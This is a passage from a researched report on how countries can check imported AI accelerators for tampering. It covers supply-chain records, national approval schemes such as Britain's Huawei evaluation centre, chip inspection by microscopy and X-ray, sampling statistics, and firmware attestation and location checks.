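Design documents are the hardest to get, partly because the seller doesn't own all of them. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on verifiable chips from a blockchain research company, explains that designers license circuits such as memory controllers from other companies and can't publish them. Foundries' confidentiality agreements also cover the finished layout. Even if Nvidia were willing to show a customer the full layout of a GPU, it would probably need TSMC's consent. Buyers can't realistically insist on an open design either, since the most advanced process with public design files that Flashbots found was 130 nm. A buyer is more likely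 to be allowed to read firmware code in a supervised room and to get a list of the chip's test modes and remote functions.

### Tracing each part

A useful provenance record links an accelerator's serial number to the production batches of its logic dies, memory and board, and names every company that handled them. As many as ten parties may have access to a chip between the foundry and delivery, according to Flashbots. Repairs and refurbishment add more. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that no single company sees the whole chain. They were writing about microcontrollers, which are much simpler than accelerators.

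Such a record has no standard form yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the problem in January 2026, with Google, Microsoft, AMD and Intel among the participants. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026) report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that companies would accept common standards but didn't want to reveal proprietary data or give up their own systems. They also couldn't agree on who should pay. The participants hoped to agree on a minimum set of data within a year and to have automated records by 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 NIST was only about to start on a prototype, so for now a country buying accelerators has to write its own requirements.

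A buyer checking a chip's security mainly needs a record of the companies that could change its circuits, firmware or finished hardware, which is probably a few dozen. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), urged NIST to avoid even well-meaning efforts that could raise its members' costs, and pointed out that thousands of suppliers contribute to a single wafer. The record can leave out suppliers that have no way to add a backdoor, such as those selling cleaning chemicals, even if their products could ruin a wafer.

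An accurate supply-chain record helps an inspector decide where to look. If someone later finds an altered chip, the record also shows which other machines contain parts from the same batch. It doesn't show that a part is unaltered.

### Official approval schemes

Most governments don't negotiate these conditions for each purchase. They decide in advance which suppliers or products their agencies and network operators may use.

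| Model | What officials check | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| List of trusted suppliers | Who owns the supplier and where its key parts come from | An insider or a hacked supplier |
| Security certification | One version of a product, in a laboratory | Later versions, and flaws the laboratory didn't look for |
| Ban by company or country of origin | Who made the product or its parts | Tampering by anyone else |
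| Review of individual purchases | The supplier, the product and the risk of a cut-off | Anything the reviewers can't see in the evidence they get |
| Evaluation centre | Source code and equipment, over several years | Altered silicon, and code that differs from the product |

India uses a list for its telecoms networks. Since June 2021, operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only if the office of the National Cyber Security Coordinator has approved both the source and the product. They don't have to replace older equipment and can keep maintaining and updating it, so an attacker who controls the updates for an older device could still attack through them.

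The best-known certification standard is Common Criteria, under which a laboratory tests a product against a list of security claims. Flashbots criticises it for rewarding secret designs, because evaluators rate a product as harder to attack if an attacker would need confidential information. Certified products can still have serious flaws. In 2017, researchers found that certified security chips from the German company Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

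Section 5949 of a US defence law passed in December 2022 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or the storage-chip maker YMTC. The ban takes effect in December 2027. An Ascend accelerator with SMIC dies is easy to identify. But a server from an American company might contain a cheap SMIC power chip that nobody at the company knows about, and finding it requires the kind of record that the industry hasn't agreed on. The law lets contractors rely on their suppliers' written assurances without an outside audit.

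The European Union may also introduce a mandatory ban. In July 2026 its legislators were still considering a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give telecoms operators three years to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, mainly Huawei and ZTE, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026). Germany and Spain publicly opposed this requirement in May. For now, each member state decides how strictly to follow the EU's voluntary 2020 guidelines.

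A study commissioned by seven groups of operators estimated that removing Chinese equipment would cost €30–40 billion, about three times the European Commission's estimate of €10–13 billion. Much of the difference comes from fixed and transport networks, which the Commission left out. For mobile networks alone, the study's estimate is €16–22 billion, only 60–70% higher than the Commission's. Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty* reports the consultancy Strand Consult's objections that operators would replace much of this equipment anyway and that about 70 EU 5G networks already use only trusted suppliers.

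Excluding a supplier before installing its hardware avoids the cost of removal but still reduces competition. The operators' study forecasts a 24% rise in mobile equipment prices. Accelerator prices could rise more because accelerators have fewer good substitutes.

China reviews individual purchases. Operators of critical infrastructure must ask for a review if a product could affect national security, and officials consider whether outsiders could take control of the product and whether its supply could be cut off for political reasons. The supplier must promise in the contract not to take control of the equipment illegally or stop deliveries and support without good reason. Regulators can fine an operator up to ten times the purchase price for using a product that hasn't passed a required review, and the amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 keeps this penalty. Officials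 have a lot of discretion in these reviews. When China banned Micron, for example, it published no technical evidence, so other countries can't learn from that review.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain's inspection of Huawei is probably the best public example of a country checking a foreign supplier in depth. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, had the final say on what HCSEC tested. The head of the NCSC chaired the board that supervised the work, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year.

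The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and premises approved to hold all of Huawei's source code. That year it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The problems included default passwords and errors that could let an attacker crash equipment. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board still said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

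One reason was that the centre couldn't prove it was reading the right code. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary files that a device runs. Huawei could in theory have shown the centre clean source code and shipped binaries built from different code. To rule this out, the centre tried to build the binaries itself and compare them with Huawei's.

This failed at first because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools produced different output each time, and the centre couldn't easily recreate many of the build environments. Huawei did produce a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions their networks didn't have.

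The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei had provided eight product builds that met the NCSC's expectations by the end of 2020. Huawei had also fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products. Ten years after the centre opened, it still depended on Huawei's cooperation. The hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests that year, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to test.

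In July 2020, before that report came out, the government announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and set a 2027 deadline for removing the rest from 5G networks (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). It did so because new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. In October 2022 it sent legally binding directions to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

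The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* gives the formal reasons. Huawei now had to make chips with "unknown and untested tools", which made adequate assurance much harder and "potentially impossible". The notice also cites Chinese laws that can force companies to help the state, the defects the centre had found, and the danger of depending on one company. In 2019 Huawei had an estimated 44% of Britain's full-fibre network and 35% of its mobile access network.

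The centre was good at finding ordinary flaws, which helped Britain manage equipment it already had. But its knowledge lost much of its value when the supply chain changed. A similar centre for Huawei's Ascend accelerators would have this problem almost constantly, because Huawei keeps switching to new SMIC processes and new sources of memory.

A centre for accelerators should ask for the build tools along with the source code and require a repeatable build before the first delivery. It could check only software this way, because a buyer can't manufacture a second GPU from the layout and compare it with the one delivered.

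Britain now relies more on security rules that cover equipment from every supplier, and these rules are also open to negotiation. In June 2026, the industry group techUK welcomed the government's decision to drop a proposed rule that operators restart network equipment at least monthly (*Telecoms security and resilience*). The government also postponed many new measures to December 2029.

### The US military's trusted foundries

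The US military tried to control the factories as well as the chips they made. From 2004 it paid IBM for guaranteed access to the company's American chip factories, with security-cleared staff and protection for sensitive designs. It also accredited other companies to design, package and test chips.

The military was too small a customer to keep such factories at the leading edge. It buys roughly 1% of the world's chips, and an advanced factory depends on huge commercial orders. In 2015 IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process. Designers who needed a more advanced process than GlobalFoundries offered had to go elsewhere, usually abroad.

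Accredited factories still make older chips for the military. For newer ones, the United States has partly gone back to paying a domestic manufacturer. In September 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced defence chips under the Secure Enclave programme. The military is also trying to collect evidence at each stage that a chip is sound, wherever it is made, an approach it calls "quantifiable assurance". It funds research on adding security features automatically during design and on safer packaging.

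A related idea, "zero trust", means treating no stage of production as safe by default. John Hallman of Siemens co-wrote a 2021 paper on applying it to hardware, but he told Semiconductor Engineering that doing so thoroughly was still "just too much work". He recommended starting with the most critical parts. Domestic factories need checks too, because foreign governments can recruit or pressure their workers, as Matthew Hicks of Virginia Tech pointed out in the same article.

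### Suppliers who work together

Approval schemes usually assess one company at a time, but two suppliers could cooperate on an attack. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, proposes a way to compare such combinations. An analyst picks a threat, identifies the supply chain stages where attackers could carry it out, and scores each group of attackers from 0 to 10.

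The main example is a hardware Trojan. The designer, the integrator (who combines the designer's circuits with licensed ones) and the manufacturer score 10 together. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer is more dangerous because someone who knows the circuit well can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

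These scores are the researchers' judgements and only rank the threats, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4. They also argue that more colluders would insert more Trojans, making it likelier that one escapes detection. This argument is incomplete because more Trojans also make it likelier that inspectors find at least one, and a sensible buyer would then reject the whole shipment. If inspectors had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of finding each of three Trojans independently, there would be a 27% chance that at least one escapes, but a 99.9% chance that they find at least one.

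Collusion with the tester seems more worrying. A tester can't add a Trojan to a finished die, but Rekhi and colleagues still treat testing as critical because a dishonest tester could let altered chips through. A designer and a tester working together would need only one well-hidden Trojan. The buyer should therefore have some chips tested by a laboratory that neither the designer nor the foundry owns or chose. The provenance record should also show who owns each company, because a shared owner or government makes collusion easier.

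A country that designs its own chip and has it made abroad can also use logic locking, which adds circuits that keep the chip from working properly until someone loads a secret key after manufacture. Locking makes the design harder for the foundry to understand or copy, but Rekhi and colleagues cite several ways to break the lock. It protects the designer more than the buyer, so it does little for a country that imports finished GPUs.

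### Small buyers and joint purchases

Britain got its evaluation centre because Huawei wanted to keep selling to British operators. A small country has much less to offer Nvidia. An order for 10,000 accelerators would be about 0.2% of Nvidia's estimated production in 2026, and Nvidia can easily sell them to someone else while accelerators are scarce.

The same country has more influence over the companies that build servers, because many of them compete for its order. It can ask them for a full list of the board's parts and choose a model whose remote-management controller runs open-source firmware. Some conditions require little of the seller, such as advance notice of any change in parts and permission to cut open chips the buyer has paid for.

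Governments already buy computing power together. The EuroHPC programme, which the EU runs with more than 30 countries, bought JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. The British government plans to combine about £1 billion a year of its own cloud purchases, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly*.

A joint purchase adds only limited bargaining power. Ten countries buying 10,000 accelerators each would still take under 2% of Nvidia's production. They would save more by sharing the cost of inspection. If a code-reading room and a laboratory cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), each country would pay $2 million, and the seller would have to protect its secrets in one place instead of ten.

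Sharing also creates problems. If all ten countries use the same hardware and firmware, one backdoor could affect them all. They would need to agree before the purchase on who may read the code and who can reject a shipment. The dispute over Huawei within the EU suggests that agreeing won't be easy. A country with particularly sensitive military systems may want to share the laboratory but keep its own spare parts and decide for itself when to install updates.

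## Inspecting and testing the chips

A laboratory that receives a shipment of accelerators can run cheap tests on all of them and expensive tests on a few. The cheap tests leave the accelerators working but reveal little about the circuits inside, and the best-proven method for seeing individual circuits destroys the chip.

| Method, from cheap to costly | What it can find | Does the chip survive? | Largest tested example |
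|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and X-rays of boards | Added, missing or swapped parts | Yes | Whole server boards |
| Functional tests | Faults, and Trojans that the test happens to trigger | Yes | Two small processors, in simulation |
| Power measurements | Unusual activity during the test | Yes | One microcontroller |
| Infrared imaging | Large changes to a die's layout | Yes | Whole dies, but too blurred to show single gates |
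| Electron microscopy | Added or replaced gates | No | About 2 mm² of a 90 nm chip and 1 mm² of a 28 nm chip |
| Synchrotron X-ray imaging | Wires and transistors in three dimensions | Only if nobody cuts out a sample | A piece of a 16 nm chip, 25 by 93 micrometres |

### Boards and functional tests

The server board is the easiest place to start because its parts are large enough to see. An inspector photographs both sides and compares them with the parts list, or with pictures of a board that the server maker has vouched for. X-rays also show the solder joints under a chip and anything buried between the board's layers. Electronics factories already X-ray boards to find bad joints, so the equipment is easy to buy. A buyer might have found the tiny chips that Bloomberg reported on Supermicro's boards this way, if they existed. An accelerator with altered circuits would pass these checks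 because it looks the same from outside.

Next, the laboratory can run programs on each accelerator and check the answers. These functional tests catch broken chips and crude counterfeits, such as an old chip with a new label. They rarely catch a Trojan, which does nothing until its trigger arrives. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

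Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to improve those odds in *COVERT*. They assumed that an attacker will build the trigger from events that rarely happen inside a processor, such as an unusual memory error. They simulated an open-source processor running ordinary programs and listed the signals that were rarely active. A language model then wrote short programs to cause each rare event. When a program failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

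The researchers then ran these programs on two other open-source processors, whose designs they hadn't used when writing the programs. The programs caused 83% of the rare events on one processor and 85% on the other. On the first, the researchers also tried to trigger combinations of events, some with a calculated probability below one in a quadrillion. They succeeded with between 60% and nearly 100% of these combinations, depending on the part of the processor.

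This is still a long way from testing an accelerator. Hasan and colleagues worked in simulation, where they could watch every signal. Someone testing a real chip mostly sees its output, so a Trojan that copied a key could activate during the test unnoticed. They also counted a signal as rare if it spent up to 5% of the time in its less common state, and an attacker could choose a much rarer one. One of the two processors, PicoRV32, is so simple that it has no cache. The method also starts from a public design similar to the chip under test, and no such design exists for a modern Nvidia GPU.

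### Power measurements and infrared images

Circuits use power when they switch, so an added circuit or altered program can change how much power a chip draws. Thummala and colleagues tested whether software could recognise such changes in a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind that monitors a drone's battery. After recording its power use while it encrypted data, they trained a model on 1,600 normal recordings. The model then had to pick out recordings made with altered firmware.

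It flagged 93.2% of them at a setting that also flagged 1% of the normal ones. Its success varied a lot when the researchers tested one change at a time:

| Change to the firmware | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|
| Extra code that runs when the input starts with a certain byte | 100% |
| Extra delay after each encryption | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in each encrypted output | 53% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% |

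As the researchers had expected, the model did not detect the hidden command, because the test never used it. The perfect score for the extra code is more surprising, since random inputs would start with the right byte in only one of every 256 runs on average. Either the inputs triggered the code much more often, or the model detected the added check itself.

All the changes were in firmware, including the extra code that the paper calls a hardware Trojan, and the recordings came from one microcontroller in a single session. The researchers therefore don't yet know whether the method can tell an altered chip from a clean one that happens to draw slightly more power.

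That problem would be worse with accelerators. The HAMLOCK Trojan's estimated extra power was mostly below 0.05% in circuits much smaller than a GPU. Even at 0.05%, it would add only half a watt to an accelerator drawing 1,000 watts. If clean accelerators of the same model differ by 3% (an assumed figure), they vary by 30 watts. Better measurements could separate some of this variation from the Trojan's effect, but nobody has shown this for a data-centre GPU.

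Power screening might still help a laboratory choose which accelerators to examine more closely. Suppose it worked as well on a shipment of 10,000 accelerators as it did on the microcontroller, and 10 of the accelerators were altered. It would flag about 9 of the altered ones and 100 clean ones, leaving the laboratory with about 109 to examine instead of 10,000.

An inspector can use an infrared camera to see inside the die without damaging it. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, and manufacturers normally mount GPUs with the back of the die facing the cooler, so an inspector who removes the cooler and any lid can photograph the circuits from behind. But infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nm can't normally separate features less than about 500 nm apart, and the lowest wires on SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, so an inspector might notice an extra block of circuitry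 but not a few changed gates.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals to add features to a chip's gates that would make each type of gate easy to recognise in infrared light. This could help a country that designs its own chips, but an importer can't add the features to finished chips.

### Four chips under an electron microscope

An electron microscope can show a chip's individual gates, but only after someone removes the material covering them. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

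Designers build most digital circuits from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. They fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing, and an attacker could replace these with working ones. In the test, one team made ten changes per chip. It couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch. A second team had to find the changes:

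1. It milled away most of the silicon from the back of the chip.
2. It dissolved the rest with a chemical until the transistor layer was visible.
3. It photographed this layer piece by piece with an electron microscope, and software stitched the pictures together.
4. Software matched the picture to the design file and compared each cell with another of the same type. It also looked for working cells where the file showed filler.

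| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

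An accelerator die is hundreds of times larger, so at the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 1.7 years to image 400 mm². If a newer process had features half as wide, the images would need four times as many pixels, and the job would take almost seven years. Ten microscopes working on ten identical chips could do it in about eight months, and a government could afford that for an important chip.

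The false alarms would be harder to manage. At the 28 nm chip's rate, a 400 mm² die would produce about 150,000 of them. Checking each for one minute would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

### Different cells that look the same

After the 2023 study, Steffen Becker, one of its researchers, suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the changes the team had missed. In 2026, Becker and the rest of Dorschel's group found all 40 changes in the same images with a simpler method. They located the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and checked whether each cell's dots fitted another cell type better than the one in the design file. This also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but produced more on the 65 nm chip, where bright marks in the images looked like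 vias.

The same study found a more serious problem, which is that the changes in the original test were random, while a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues averaged images of up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise, then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. They scored each pair from 0 (no vias in the same place) to 1 (all vias in the same place).

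The average score was about 0.35–0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28 nm one. Five pairs of cells at 28 nm scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes do opposite jobs. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on unchanged, but the two can have identical via patterns.

The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made the processor give every program full privileges. The swaps needed no new wires. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered processors, but they had pictures of nearly all the cells, so they could tell what the microscope would have shown.

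A functional test would catch this particular backdoor as soon as a test program performed an operation the chip should have blocked. To hide the backdoor from such a test, the attacker would have to add a trigger, which would require changing many more cells and leave more changes to find under a microscope. Using both functional tests and microscope inspection is therefore much better than using either one alone.

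Sharper images alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the lookalike cells have their vias in the same places. Some electron microscope methods can reveal how the manufacturer treated the silicon to make each transistor, which might distinguish the cells, but using them across a whole die would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues expect newer processes to have more lookalikes, which would affect every current accelerator. Their evidence comes mostly from one 28 nm cell library.

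A chip designer can avoid the risk by leaving out cells that look identical. When the researchers told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the identical 28 nm pairs, the resulting processor was 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer match any cell in the design. A country that designs its own accelerator should do this before sending the layout to a foreign foundry, but an importer has no control over which cells the designer used.

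### Checking a chip without its design

The electron microscope test depended on having the design file. A country that designs its own accelerator has that file and can check whether a foreign foundry changed anything, but an importer of Nvidia GPUs usually doesn't have the file.

Even if Nvidia supplied the layout, a perfect match would clear only the companies that handled the chip after the design was finished. A backdoor designed by Nvidia's own engineers would be in both the layout and the silicon.

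An importer could compare accelerators with each other. If one differs from the rest, someone may have swapped it in transit or altered one batch. The manufacturer may also have made an ordinary revision, so the importer would need to ask the manufacturer. Comparing accelerators would not reveal a backdoor that is the same in all of them.

It could also compare parts of the same die. A large GPU contains more than a hundred nearly identical calculating units, and an extra circuit in one of them should stand out. This wouldn't reveal a change to every unit or to a part that appears only once.

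The most ambitious option is to reconstruct the whole circuit from photographs and search it for anything suspicious. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) presents a tool for the search. The software converts a circuit into a network of simple gates, learns which connections are typical and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. It doesn't need a chip known to be untampered for comparison, but it needs a netlist, which is a complete list of the gates and the connections between them. An importer would have to reconstruct the netlist by photographing the die layer by layer.

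The largest circuit tested had 9.87 million nodes. An accelerator might have a thousand times as many. If inspectors checked the most suspicious 0.1% of gates, they would have to examine about 10,000 in the tested circuit and 10 million in such an accelerator.

Access to a design can also reveal weaknesses that nobody planted. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied one part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In simulation, this part accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. That may be harmless, because another part of a finished chip could make the check. A buyer with the design can find out which part does so, rather than having to guess from tests on a sealed chip.

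### X-ray images at 4 nanometres

X-rays can show a chip's wires and transistors in three dimensions without removing any layers. The sharpest images come from a method called ptychography. A machine moves the chip through a narrow X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps, and a detector records how the rays scatter at each step. A computer combines the patterns into a picture, then combines pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The beam comes from a synchrotron, a ring the size of a large building in which fast-moving electrons give off X-rays.

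The current record for X-ray imaging is a resolution of 4 nm. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains how researchers at this Swiss laboratory improved on their 2017 record of 15 nm. They found that the beam's wobble was blurring the images, so they took many short exposures at each point and grouped those with the beam in the same position. With this method, they imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip.

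The X-ray test required cutting a sample less than 5 micrometres wide from the chip with an ion beam. The cutting ruined the chip, but the X-rays left the sample intact.

The paper in *Nature* gives the method's speed as 14,000 "resolution elements" a second. If each element is a cube 4 nm wide, the time needed for a 400 mm² die, imaged to a depth of 5 micrometres, is:

volume = 400 mm² × 0.005 mm = 2 mm³

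elements = 2 mm³ ÷ (0.000004 mm)³ ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁶

time = 3.1 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 14,000 per second ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 70,000 years

In one year, the machine would cover a square about 75 micrometres on each side, less than the width of many human hairs.

A coarser image takes much less time to produce. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) describes an experiment at an American synchrotron in which researchers scanned a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours. They recorded about 60,000 beam positions from each of some 350 angles and produced an image with points 14 nm apart. At that speed, scanning a 400 mm² die would take about 240 years.

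Synchrotrons are also improving. *SLS-2*, a paper on the upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron, projected that the useful part of its beam would become about 40 times stronger. If that sped up imaging by the same factor, the 70,000 years would fall to about 1,800. A year of imaging would then cover a square about half a millimetre on each side. That might be enough for one small but important block, such as the circuit that checks firmware signatures, if the inspector knew where it was.

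Anthony Levi of the University of Southern California, who worked on the 4 nm images, thinks a few upgrades would leave "no real barrier" to offering even finer chip imaging as a service, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024). But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), including Levi, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to speed them up by making use of chips' regular, flat layers. Levi may well be right about small samples, but imaging a whole die in a year would require a 70,000-fold improvement in speed.

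Laminography, a related X-ray method, can image part of a chip without cutting it out. Researchers tilt the flat chip in the beam and scan a small region of it. The Paul Scherrer Institute used this method to image a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution. The X-rays can still damage the chip, so an operator should be careful about putting a scanned accelerator back into use.

Some X-ray microscopes fit in an ordinary laboratory. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a resolution of 77 nm without a synchrotron. That should be enough to image packaging connections and a chip's thick upper wires, but the lowest wires on an advanced chip are less than half that distance apart. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) imaged part of a 130 nm chip without cutting it out, but they first had to add a layer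 of platinum to the circuit.

### How many chips to test

If someone altered only some of the accelerators, an inspector could pick a sample that happens to contain only clean ones. Suppose a share p of a large shipment is altered and the test never makes a mistake. The chance that n randomly chosen accelerators are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered accelerator, the inspector needs

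n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounded up. The last column of the table assumes that testing destroys each accelerator and that each costs $40,000.

| Share altered | Accelerators to test | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | 299 | $12 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $120 million |

For an order of 10,000 accelerators, the bottom row would mean destroying 30% of the purchase. The true number would be a little lower, about 2,590, because each clean accelerator the inspector removes makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be altered. No buyer would destroy that many. A buyer could afford to destroy 20, but that would give only an 18% chance of finding an alteration that affects 1% of the order.

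These numbers are also correct only if the test detects every altered accelerator in the sample. If 1% of the accelerators are altered and the test detects an altered one only half the time, the inspector needs 598 samples instead of 299.

If the foundry changed the masks, every accelerator contains the same altered circuit. The inspector then needs only one sample, and testing more won't make up for a weak test. A test that misses the circuit in one accelerator will probably miss it in the next 298 too, and comparing the accelerators with each other won't reveal it because they all match. The laboratory needs a test that can detect a few wrong gates among billions, which usually requires the chip's design.

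Extra samples are still useful because the laboratory can image a different area on each die, or average images from several dies to reduce noise.

For detecting tampering in transit, a quick test of the whole shipment is worth more than a detailed examination of 20 accelerators, even if the quick test misses some of the altered ones. An attacker may have swapped only 10 accelerators out of 10,000. A random sample of 20 would probably include none of them, while testing the whole shipment lets the buyer compare them with the 9,990 clean ones.

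## Checking firmware, device identity and location reporting

A clean laboratory result can quickly go out of date because the maker can send an accelerator new firmware. Many recent accelerators support remote attestation, in which the accelerator produces a signed statement of its identity and loaded firmware on request. An operator can repeat this check every day without opening a server. Governments that restrict exports want to use the same signatures to locate accelerators, which makes some importers suspicious of a useful security feature.

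### From switching on to a signed report

Most secure chips follow roughly the same steps, which Flashbots outlines:

1. Before delivery, each chip gets a secret key that no other chip has. The maker keeps a list of the matching public keys, which can check the secret keys' signatures but can't create them.
2. When the chip switches on, a small piece of code fixed in the silicon loads the firmware and checks the maker's signature on it.
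3. The chip calculates a hash of the firmware, which is a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this a measurement.
4. A checking service sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with its measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The service checks the signature against the list of public keys and compares the measurements with the values for approved firmware.

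Nvidia offers this check as part of Fleet Intelligence, its free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says the service tests each GPU daily or on demand and shows the operator whether it passed. The company controls nearly every part of the process:

| Part of the check | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Secret key | Stored in the GPU, with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia |
| Key that signs the firmware | Nvidia |
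| Approved measurements | Nvidia, which generates them when it builds the firmware |
| Software that collects the report | The operator, who installs a program that Nvidia wrote |
| Checking service | Nvidia |

The check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. GPUs from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, H200 and H20, can use Fleet Intelligence, but without attestation, according to Nvidia's technical guide *RPM Installation*.

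### What a pass proves

A pass is good evidence that a GPU is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia released. A counterfeit would fail because it has no key that Nvidia recognises. A GPU would also fail if someone had replaced its firmware on the way to the customer.

But a pass doesn't show that the firmware is harmless. If the US government ordered Nvidia to add an instruction that stops certain GPUs on a certain date, Nvidia would sign the new firmware and generate new approved measurements, and every GPU running it would pass. Nvidia says the check also makes sure that the configuration is up to date, so a GPU that still had the old, harmless version might fail. Attestation therefore helps an importer worried about thieves and smugglers much more than one worried about Nvidia or the US government.

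The check doesn't reveal altered silicon either, because the chip measures its firmware, not its own circuits. If an attacker exploits a bug after the firmware has loaded, the measurements may stay the same.

Flashbots points out that the user also has to trust two things the check can't test: that the checking service doesn't issue false certificates, and that nobody has a copy of the chip's secret key. Whether anyone could have a copy depends on how the key got there. If a company generates the key outside the chip and writes it in, as Intel did with one of the secrets in its SGX security system, the company could keep a copy. Apple's Secure Enclave instead generates its key inside the chip from electrical noise and stores it by burning tiny fuses. Nvidia doesn't explain in its description of Fleet Intelligence which method it uses. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have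 also defeated some attestation systems.

Customers in different countries could check that they all received the same firmware by comparing the short measurements from attestation instead of whole files. An importer could also run its own checking service, using public keys and approved measurements that Nvidia supplied in advance, so that it could keep checking its GPUs if Nvidia cut off access to its own servers. Both methods work only if the code that takes the measurements reports them accurately, and Nvidia supplies that code too.

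### Estimating location from signal delay

An accelerator's signature can also help show where it is. The usual proposal is to measure how long the accelerator takes to answer a message. Satellite navigation isn't suitable because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

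A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so a round trip of 10 ms gives

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

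The accelerator is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the round-trip time, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If these delays took 6 ms of a 10 ms round trip, the accelerator would be within 400 km, but the measurement would only show that it was within 1,000 km.

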